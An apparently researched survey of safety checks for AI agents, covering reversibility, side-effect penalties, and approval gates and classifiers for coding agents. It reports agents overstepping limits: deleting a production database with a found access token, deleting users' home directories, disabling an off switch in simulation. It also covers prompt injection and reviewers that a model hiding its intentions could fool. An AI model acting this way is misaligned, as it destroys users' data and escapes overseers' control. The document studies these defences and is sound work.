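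where p is the probability with the answer and q the probability without it. If the increase reaches a limit, the system withholds the answer. Raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, while raising it from 50% to 51% counts as only 0.04.

Here p and q approximate averages over all theories, not the estimate of the most cautious plausible theory. In the variation of the fire exit example where theory 3 had a posterior of 0.05, the average allowed the robot to park, but Proposition 4.5 with α = 0.03 would still have rejected parking. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a cautious limit to allow for estimation errors.

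The comparison also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. For systems that act, according to the paper, the designer must supply a conservative default action, which amounts to a fallback policy. Small increases in the probability of harm can also accumulate. If the probability starts at 1% and each of 50 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds, it ends at about 60%. The designer therefore has to limit the total increase separately, for example with a risk budget like the one described for shields.

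Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that the predictor might systematically understate harm in order to cause it. Under the theorem, the probability that training produces such a predictor is at most C · R. R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors among untrained ones at any given level of error, and C measures how much training can increase that proportion. They argue that both are small enough for the bound to be useful, but neither can be computed directly in practice.

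The theorem also measures safety by what the data imply, so it doesn't help if the data don't reveal a hazard. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### Defining harm to include lost options

All these bounds apply only to the harm event as defined. If the event is "the car hits the wall within the next second", a car travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the wall, is allowed to hold its speed for a second, even though it will then be too close to stop in time.

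The designer can instead define harm as "the car will crash even if it brakes fully after this action". The probability of harm is then 1, so the check rejects the action. Defining harm this way turns the harm bound into a feasibility check that allows for uncertainty about the safety rule.

The event should name a particular fallback policy. Suppose that under one theory the car can safely swerve left but not right, and under another it can safely swerve right but not left. If harm means "no safe manoeuvre exists", its probability is zero under both theories and the action passes. But the safe direction is still unknown, and the car may not be able to determine it in time. If harm means "swerving left will fail", its probability is high under the second theory, so the check rejects the action as long as that theory remains plausible.

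A designer can also define the harmful event to include the loss of other people's options. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give the example of a system that significantly reduces people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. They leave the choice of event to the designer and call it a very difficult normative question. A guardrail against only the event in their example would protect human control of the system, but it would not stop a robot from blocking a fire exit.

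## Reversibility as a substitute for unlisted constraints

Every check so far needs some description of harm, even if it is only one theory among many. A system can do without such a description if it prefers actions that it can undo. For example, it would tend to avoid breaking a glass, which is irreversible whether or not anyone has listed it as a failure.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe specification as a process that repeats. Designers give an agent an objective, watch what it does and correct the objective. If the agent has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

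1. Designers cannot list every harm in advance.
2. They will notice some unlisted harms after the agent has caused them.
3. If the harmful action is reversible, someone can undo it and correct the specification. If it is irreversible, the correction cannot repair the damage.
4. An agent with an incomplete specification should therefore prefer reversible actions.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The third holds only if someone notices the harm in time, still has the power to undo it, and can tolerate what happens in the meantime. The robot parked in front of a fire exit can drive away at any moment, so parking there is reversible, but if a fire breaks out first, moving the robot afterwards will not help the people who were trapped.

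If a system starts in the true safe set, takes an action, and can then return to its starting state without passing through a failure, the state it returns from must also be in the safe set. This holds even if some failures are unlisted, but without a complete list nobody can confirm that the way back avoids them all. The system also needs a model that includes the possible breakages, as a shield does, but it can then avoid them without a rule that forbids them.

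### Reversibility in planning

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, define reversibility for STRIPS, a standard way to describe planning problems. A state is the set of facts that are currently true. An action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. An action a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions π, called the reverse plan, satisfies

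π[a[s]] = s

for every state s in S where a is possible. Here a[s] is the state after the action, and π[a[s]] is the state after the reverse plan.

Whether an action is uniformly reversible depends on the set of states S. Suppose a robot can perform the action "switch on the lamp" whenever it is in the room, even if the lamp is already on. Switching the lamp off afterwards restores the original state only if the lamp was off to begin with. The action is therefore uniformly reversible over the states where the lamp is off, but not over all states. The robot could get around this by first recording whether the lamp is on.

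*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) extends reversibility to actions with costs and uncertain outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has a way back that may succeed, and strongly reversible if some policy guarantees the return. In the paper's example, each action an online shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. The agent can undo adding an item to the cart at a cost of 1.

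Placing the order is harder to undo. If the item has not shipped, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent has to return it first, and the total is 12. The product may also become unavailable while the agent is adding it, which forces another search. This could happen any number of times, so the total is 12 only if all goes well, and it has no upper limit in the worst case. Canonaco and colleagues suggest treating an action as low-risk only if the total for undoing it is guaranteed to be small.

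### Learning reversibility from experience

A robot rarely has a complete list of its actions' effects, but it can learn which ones it can undo. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do the task and a second, the reset policy, to return the robot to its starting state. It also trains a value function for the reset policy. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. A safety filter switches to the reset policy when this probability falls below a threshold, and nobody has to label failures.

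In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets needed by 78% without increasing the steps needed to learn the task. A simulated robot that pushed a puck reached the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. The filter cannot prevent every mistake, because an untrained reset policy may not recognise a dangerous state.

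In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate an action's reversibility from the order of events. They define its degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of ever returning to the state where the system took it. This is hard to calculate, so they instead train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first, given the two in random order. The network can reliably order images of a whole glass and a broken one, because the glass is always whole first, but it can do little better than chance with images of an open door and a closed one, because either comes first about equally often.

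Let p be the estimated probability that the original state comes after the action's result, given that both appear in a recording. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that p is at least half the probability that the current policy returns to the original state. The factor is a half because each state comes second only half the time when the system keeps going back and forth between them. So if p is 0.05, the policy returns at most 10% of the time.

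That policy may never try to undo the action. If it takes every available action with probability at least ρ, an action that can be reversed within K steps has a p of at least ρᴷ/2. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push that takes 17 moves to undo. With four equally likely moves, the lower limit on p is about 3 in 100 billion, so the theorem can't be used to tell a difficult undo from an impossible one. In practice, their network's estimates closely matched the true reversibility of Sokoban moves.

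They also used the estimates to reject actions. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a garden where stepping on the grass spoiled it permanently. The network learned from recordings of random walking, with no rule about grass. A filter that rejected actions with an estimate below 0.2 prevented all damage while the agent learned to reach its goal, although learning was slower. If the threshold is too high, the agent may be unable to do its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using the same threshold for every state, and using a fixed time window, which can miss longer ways back.

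### Penalties for lost options

A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so that it acts irreversibly only if the benefit is large enough:

total reward = r − β · d(s, s′).

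Here r is the task reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and d measures how far the current state s differs from a baseline state s′. The simplest measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this measure already gives the maximum penalty for breaking one vase, so breaking a hundred adds no penalty.

Relative reachability solves this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

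d(s, s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all N states x, and R(s, x) is how easily the agent can reach x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x and 0 if it cannot.

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, giving eight states. If all three are intact, the agent can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. With β = 10, the penalty for breaking one vase is 5 points, which outweighs the gain from a slightly shorter route but not the gain from an omelette worth 50.

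Each further broken vase adds only half as much to the penalty as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add about as much as breaking the other ninety-nine combined. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, but the designer then has to specify which states matter, which is part of what reversibility was supposed to avoid.

Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of additional goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of it the agent could achieve after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

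R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that breaks a vase or a detour that does not:

| Additional goal | Do nothing | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the charger | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Reach the door | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The shortcut changes the values by 10 + 0 + 2 = 12, out of a total of 20, so its relative change is 0.6. The detour changes them by 1, so its relative change is 1/20 = 0.05. With λ = 0.67, the penalty reduces the shortcut's worth from 1 point to 0.60 and the detour's from 0.9 to 0.87, so the robot takes the detour.

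The formula also penalises the shortcut for making the door easier to reach. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps more of its goals attainable than one that accepts it. If only losses counted, an agent could hide from its designers without a penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found this problem in a simulation where the agent could disable its off switch. When the baseline was never acting, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for all changes did not.

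The additional goals do not have to include the designer's real one. In Turner and colleagues' small grid worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many. But these goals measure only what the agent can still achieve, so they can miss harm to people. For example, a robot parked in front of a fire exit blocks people's escape while keeping almost all of its own options.

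*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models, and adjusts λ after each observed failure.

### Compared with what?

Both penalties depend on the baseline, and some natural baselines lead to strange behaviour. The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The customer can't un-eat the sushi, so the agent took it off the belt to avoid the penalty for an irreversible change.

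A second option for the baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent leaves the customer alone, but it may undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescue counted as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt so that it would break.

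The stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. Some effects are delayed, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt, so the agent also has to simulate what happens after each action. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility preservation neither undid their own changes nor prevented changes they hadn't caused. These tests used tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues note that computing relative reachability exactly is impractical for anything larger.

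Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but they know of no general way to define such a default.

### Compensation and POLAR

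Software agents often cannot restore the previous state but can compensate for their actions. Database engineers use the saga pattern, which divides a long transaction into steps and gives each a compensating transaction to run if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. An agent can exactly reverse the creation of a new file by deleting it. It cannot reverse a mistaken email but can compensate by sending a correction, and it may have no remedy for a settled payment.

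They use this classification when a user changes a request while the agent is working. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on where it can, and continues from there. With simulated tools, it produced results about as good as starting over and wasted about one fifteenth as many steps. If the conflicting step is irreversible, no algorithm can fully satisfy the new request, so they recommend postponing irreversible steps.

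Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for an undo plan before the agent acts. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

| Tier | Relation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another tool undoes the action exactly | w |
| 2 | The action is reversible while a condition holds | w if it holds now, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | Another tool compensates for the action at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
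| 4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| 5 | The action has an effect outside the system, such as sending an email | 0 |

The weight w, at most 1, is the person's confidence in the entry. POLAR works backwards from the last proposed step and searches for a way to undo each one. The plan gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the plan if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

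Suppose an airline agent plans three steps:

- It adds a note to a booking, which another tool can delete. This is tier 1 with w = 1, so the score is 1.
- It adds a bag, which it can remove until check-in opens. This is tier 2 with w = 0.99, and check-in has not opened, so the score is 0.99.
- It changes the flight, which it can change back for a fee. This is tier 3 with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, so the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

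The plan scores 0.855 and passes. If the loss were 0.2, the third step would score 0.76 and POLAR would block the plan. If the agent also emailed a voucher, the score would be 0. Ten flight changes would score the same 0.855 as one, even though the customer might have to pay ten fees. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between undo plans that have already passed.

The hand-written relations can be incomplete too. POLAR blocks an action if nobody has entered a way to undo it, even if the action is reversible. It may also approve an action that has an irreversible side effect, if someone entered an undo but overlooked that effect. POLAR does not try out the undo plan or fully simulate the resulting state.

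Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each model and domain. The table shows the average task reward without and with POLAR:

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
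| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

The reward rose for four of the six models on airline tasks, but in only 8 of the 18 combinations overall. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on both airline and retail tasks. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers legitimately ask for.

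The airline gains may not come from the search for undo plans. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to tier 1. The airline tools have no tier 1 relations, so POLAR blocked nearly every action that would change anything. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so it may benefit from almost any filter that stops most of them.

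The reward also does not measure how much harm POLAR prevented, because a filter can raise the reward without preventing serious harm or lower it while preventing a great deal. Kang and colleagues recorded 1,745 blocked decisions but had no independent labels showing which would have been harmful.

### Reversibility classes

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a common scale for the actions of AI agents:

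- **R0:** the action has no external effect.
- **R1:** the agent can restore the previous state exactly.
- **R2:** a known further action compensates for it at a limited cost.
- **R3:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- **R4:** nothing can reverse or compensate for the effect.

An action is R1 only if the previous state is fully recorded, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An action's worst effect determines its class, and unknown actions default to R4. By default, their software asks a person before any action in R2 to R4.

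Two researchers classified 536 tools with help from AI. One of them then reviewed a sample, again with AI help, and agreed with only 75 of 148 classifications. The reviewer gave 67 of the others a higher rating and 6 a lower one. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, so people may need much clearer definitions to apply the scale consistently.

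Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to find where their software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have asked before all 29 actions, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have covered 18. The other 11 were web requests, which look like harmless reading but can send private data to an outsider. When the software treated web requests as ordinary reading, it also covered only 18, so the improvement came from recognising this way of leaking data rather than from the scale as a whole. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have made 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule.

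Their tests of actual undo commands are more informative. In one, an agent edited a file and another person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the agent's backup erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit kept it. In another test, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also deleted the new row. Both restorations satisfy the planning definition of reversibility because the final state equals the original one, yet both destroy work that nobody wanted to lose.

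Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details that are not clear from the tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered text from an unsaved plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor.

### Four hard cases

Users sometimes want an irreversible action, such as when a customer asks a company to delete their personal data. An agent that secretly kept a backup would pass a reversibility check but violate the request. A strict veto on irreversible actions blocks the deletion, while a penalty allows it if the reward is high enough. Neither method can use reversibility to distinguish a requested deletion from an accidental one, because both are equally irreversible.

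Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a public web page by mistake, then removes the page and restores every record. If the planner's facts describe only the database and the page, the action counts as fully reversed. To represent the leak, the state would also need a fact such as "outsiders have seen these records", which no action can delete. POLAR's tier 5 and Waghmare and Sufi's R4 both treat disclosure as irreversible, but only because someone foresaw this kind of harm and wrote it into the rules. A kind of lasting effect that nobody has thought of can be missing from the state as well as from a list of constraints.

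The planning definition tests whether the agent can reverse an action immediately, but people usually discover mistakes later. Suppose a bank lets customers cancel a transfer within an hour, and an accountant checks all transfers at the end of the day. Every transfer is reversible when the agent makes it, but the accountant can't cancel any that are more than an hour old. POLAR's tier 2 would miss this problem because it checks reversibility only when the agent proposes the action. A better check would simulate the action and the time people usually need to notice a mistake, then search for an undo plan.

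A veto on actions that are hard to reverse can let an option expire. Suppose a family asks an agent to sign the lease on a flat before the offer ends at noon. The veto blocks the signing, and the family loses the flat. POLAR never evaluates the decision to wait, because waiting is not a tool call. Under attainable utility preservation with the stepwise baseline, doing nothing has a penalty of zero by definition, while signing is penalised for every goal it affects. Using the starting state as the baseline would penalise losing the offer, but it would also give the agent a reason to prevent changes it did not cause, for example by taking sushi away from customers.

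A feasibility check treats waiting like any other action. It does not let the car in the earlier example hold its speed once the wall is 40 m away. But it would stop the agent from waiting past noon only if someone had listed "the family has nowhere to live" as a failure.

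## Gating the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are pieces of text that software executes to run a shell command, change a file, make a purchase or send a request to another program, for example. A gate checks a tool call before it runs, much as a safety filter checks a robot's next movement, but checking an agent's actions is harder for several reasons.

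A robot's state is mostly positions and speeds, while an agent's state includes facts that it may have no way to observe, such as whether a colleague still needs a folder or whether a backup exists. The rules are usually in prose, like "don't touch production", so the gate has to determine which actions they cover. The effects of an agent's actions also outlast the session. For example, an email stays sent, and a company may discover a wrong payment weeks after the agent made it.

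### A deleted database

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again, AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the founder, Jer Crane, says the agent's credentials failed while it was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an unrelated access token it had found that allowed almost any action.

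Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion was followed by a 30-hour outage. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company, Railway, let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume.

Railway at first seemed unable to recover the data. It later restored the data, apparently in full, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes another developer's case from July, in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and the backups restored only part of the data.

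With the delay, the company is still in the safe set after a mistaken deletion, as long as someone notices within 48 hours, whereas an immediate deletion would put it straight into the failure set. Railway could add this delay without improving the agent.

### The steps of a gate

Most gates follow the same steps:

1. Classify the action. Reading a file can usually go ahead, while deleting one needs a check.
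2. Check the action against the rules, the user's request and whatever the gate can find out about the state.
3. Approve the action, change it, block it or ask a person.

POLAR, from the previous section, is a gate that checks an action by searching for a plan to undo it. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for companies that combines the user's role, the type of data, the remaining budget and any approvals into one decision. If the agent delegates work to another agent, the second must be at least as restricted as the first. In the paper's evaluation, the gate intervened on 94.8% of events that violated policy, and the agents completed 86.9% of tasks.

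Most of these conditions concern the present action, but one concerns later ones. If an agent has used much of its budget and saved no output, the gate permits only actions that lead towards a draft, a checkpoint or another partial result. This is a simple feasibility check, because it applies while the agent still has enough budget left to produce something usable.

### How coding agents decide what needs approval

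Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that replaces most of these requests. It sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
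- Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons about the same action before making a final decision. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and leaves out tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier therefore has even less information about the state. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

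More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or searching for usable credentials, as the PocketOS agent did before it deleted the volume. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of them and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be from about 8% to 30%.

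In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had approved it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. These errors come from ambiguous wording, so better predictions of an action's effects would not fix them.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on containment. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs by default without network access and in a sandbox that the operating system enforces and that typically covers only the current workspace. It needs approval only to go outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how a second agent can give this approval based on the user's intent, the security policy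 and the likely impact. In their illustration of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven rejections, the coding agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

The reviewer does not check the agent's actions inside the sandbox. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing irreplaceable, but it may hold the only copy of a day's work. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

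A gate can't block harmful actions when it is turned off. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and without the sandbox or the reviewer. The model tried to point the home directory variable to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

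### People as approvers

Having a person approve every action adds less safety than it may seem to, because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do not simply approve everything.

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

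The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than real users. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most subscribers in August 2026, while recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The published error rates come from very different tests, so they don't rank the two products:

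| Gate | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier | 52 real actions beyond what users authorised | 17% |
| Claude Code classifier | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code classifier, later version | Attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Claude Code classifier, later version | Dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% |
| Human testers | The same dangerous commands | 86.4% |
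| Codex reviewer | Synthetic actions beyond what users authorised | 9.7% |

Agents that operate a web browser also risk prompt injection, in which a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Anthropic had the company Trajectory Labs run 720 such attacks against each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with an earlier version of Codex's reviewer. Even without the classifier, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness.

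Both products' gates mainly evaluate the present action, including whether it is reversible. Neither searches for a safe way to continue afterwards. Anthropic has moved slightly in that direction by giving its classifier the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code. This shows the classifier what the command would destroy.

### Exact checks on commands and edits

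Some mistakes are simple enough for ordinary software to catch. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) distinguishes clean failures, where an action doesn't take effect and the agent can retry, from silent failures, where the action takes effect in the wrong place with no error message.

Althoubi's checker tests whether a shell command's syntax is valid, whether the program it calls exists, and whether that program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the valid ones. The checks on syntax and program names alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Ignoring one ambiguous type of option cut false alarms to 7%. This change could not have caused any more missed errors, because the test contained no invalid options of that type.

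The check takes about 2.5 milliseconds, so there is little reason not to use it, but a command with invalid syntax or a missing program would usually have failed cleanly anyway. The safety benefit is clearer for file edits. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit runs. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused 99.1% of such edits to corrupt the file.

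An edit that quotes the text to be replaced is much safer, because it does nothing if that text can't be found. With exact matching and a rule to reject ambiguous matches, none of these edits failed silently, although only 17.6% succeeded when the file had changed. Approximate matching raised success to 97.7%, with silent failures in the remaining 2.3%. For edits with several parts, silent failures rose to 39%. Althoubi's own tool looks for a match but rejects the edit if the match is uncertain, and it made one silent error in 8,320 trials.

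These checks test only whether the current action will do what its text describes. The call that deleted the PocketOS volume was valid and did what its text described, so such a check would have approved it.

### Missing rules and missing facts

A language model can also help fill gaps in the specification. In *LCO*, a method by Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), the model first lists three to five safety constraints that the user may have left out, such as "do not delete protected files". It then generates several candidate actions and combines or rewrites them, and a second model picks the one that best balances safety and usefulness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops.

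In simulated tasks with tools, LCO reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7% with GPT-4 and from 33% to 6% with Llama 3.1 405B. Both are older models, and GPT-4 also judged which behaviour was unsafe. The method is limited to constraints that the model generates. It also has no separate check that a safe continuation exists, although a constraint written in words could require one.

Often the rule is clear but the agent lacks a fact. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that common benchmarks make this worse, because an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that checked, while an agent that pauses to ask may score nothing. They propose informed abstention, which blocks the next tool call, names what is missing and starts a specific way to get it:

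- If the call lacks required information, the agent asks for it. "Give Sarah a bonus" does not specify which Sarah or how much.
- If the agent cannot confirm something about the current state, it runs one limited check, and hands over to a person if that does not settle the matter.
- If the action makes a major commitment that the user has not explicitly approved, the agent states the consequences and asks for approval.

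The PocketOS agent should have paused for the last two reasons, because it had not confirmed which environment the volume served and nobody had approved the deletion. In tests with 144 scenarios and seven model families, gates of this kind blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability on authorised tasks. These gates check whether the present action is justified, not what will be possible after it. Like the STOP action discussed earlier, pausing also relies on waiting being safe.

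A model can treat a fact as confirmed and still be wrong. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes taking that judgement away from the agent for designated high-risk actions. The agent has no permission to carry out these actions itself. It must collect signed statements from independent sources and submit them to a hub, which applies a fixed rule to decide whether to allow the action. To release new software, for example, the agent might need proof from the testing system that all tests passed, proof from the review system that two people approved, and a clean security scan. Each statement applies to one request and expires after a short time.

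The proposal comes with a working prototype but no measured error rates. The gate checks that an action leaves a safe option only if its rules require evidence of that. For example, a rule for deleting a storage volume could require a separate backup service to confirm that it holds a recent copy and has successfully restored it. The gate would then approve the deletion only if the data could be recovered.

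Salfeld-Nebgen notes that the facts may change between the check and the action, that a source may sign a false statement, and that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each pass the check. Someone also has to list the actions that need evidence, and a dangerous action missing from the list bypasses the gate.

### ReGuard: recovery instead of refusal

If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act will not prevent the crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces ReGuard, which replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. ReGuard applies the safety value function from the earlier section to text, so it tests directly whether the agent will still be able to avoid failure.

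The filter is a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In the driving task, its input is a written description of the car's position, heading, and distances from the obstacles and the road's edges. For each proposed action, it estimates the safety value Q. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the same model supplies a replacement.

Pandya and colleagues train the model on the outcome of each action in a simulator, rather than on anyone's opinion of the action's wording. The margin is the car's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A language model writes one token at a time, so training treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The margin changes only after the last token, because the car doesn't move until the answer is complete.

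Training on safety alone could make the model write gibberish, so it may choose only from tokens that the original model considers likely. When the fallback policy writes its answer, it picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp((Q_b + βQ)/T),

where Q_b is the original model's score for the token, β sets the weight given to safety, and T controls the randomness. A higher β makes the answer safer according to the value function, while a lower one keeps it closer to ordinary language.

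In the first driving test, each fallback policy steered the car by itself and had to reach a goal without hitting anything or leaving the road:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the full state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
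| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came close to the filter that received the car's exact state. The large language models at the bottom of the table had no training for this task and are all old as of late 2026, so the table does not show how current models would do. The comparison between training signals depends less on the models' age. A policy trained on accurate judgements of its actions did well, while one trained on a language model's judgements did much worse.

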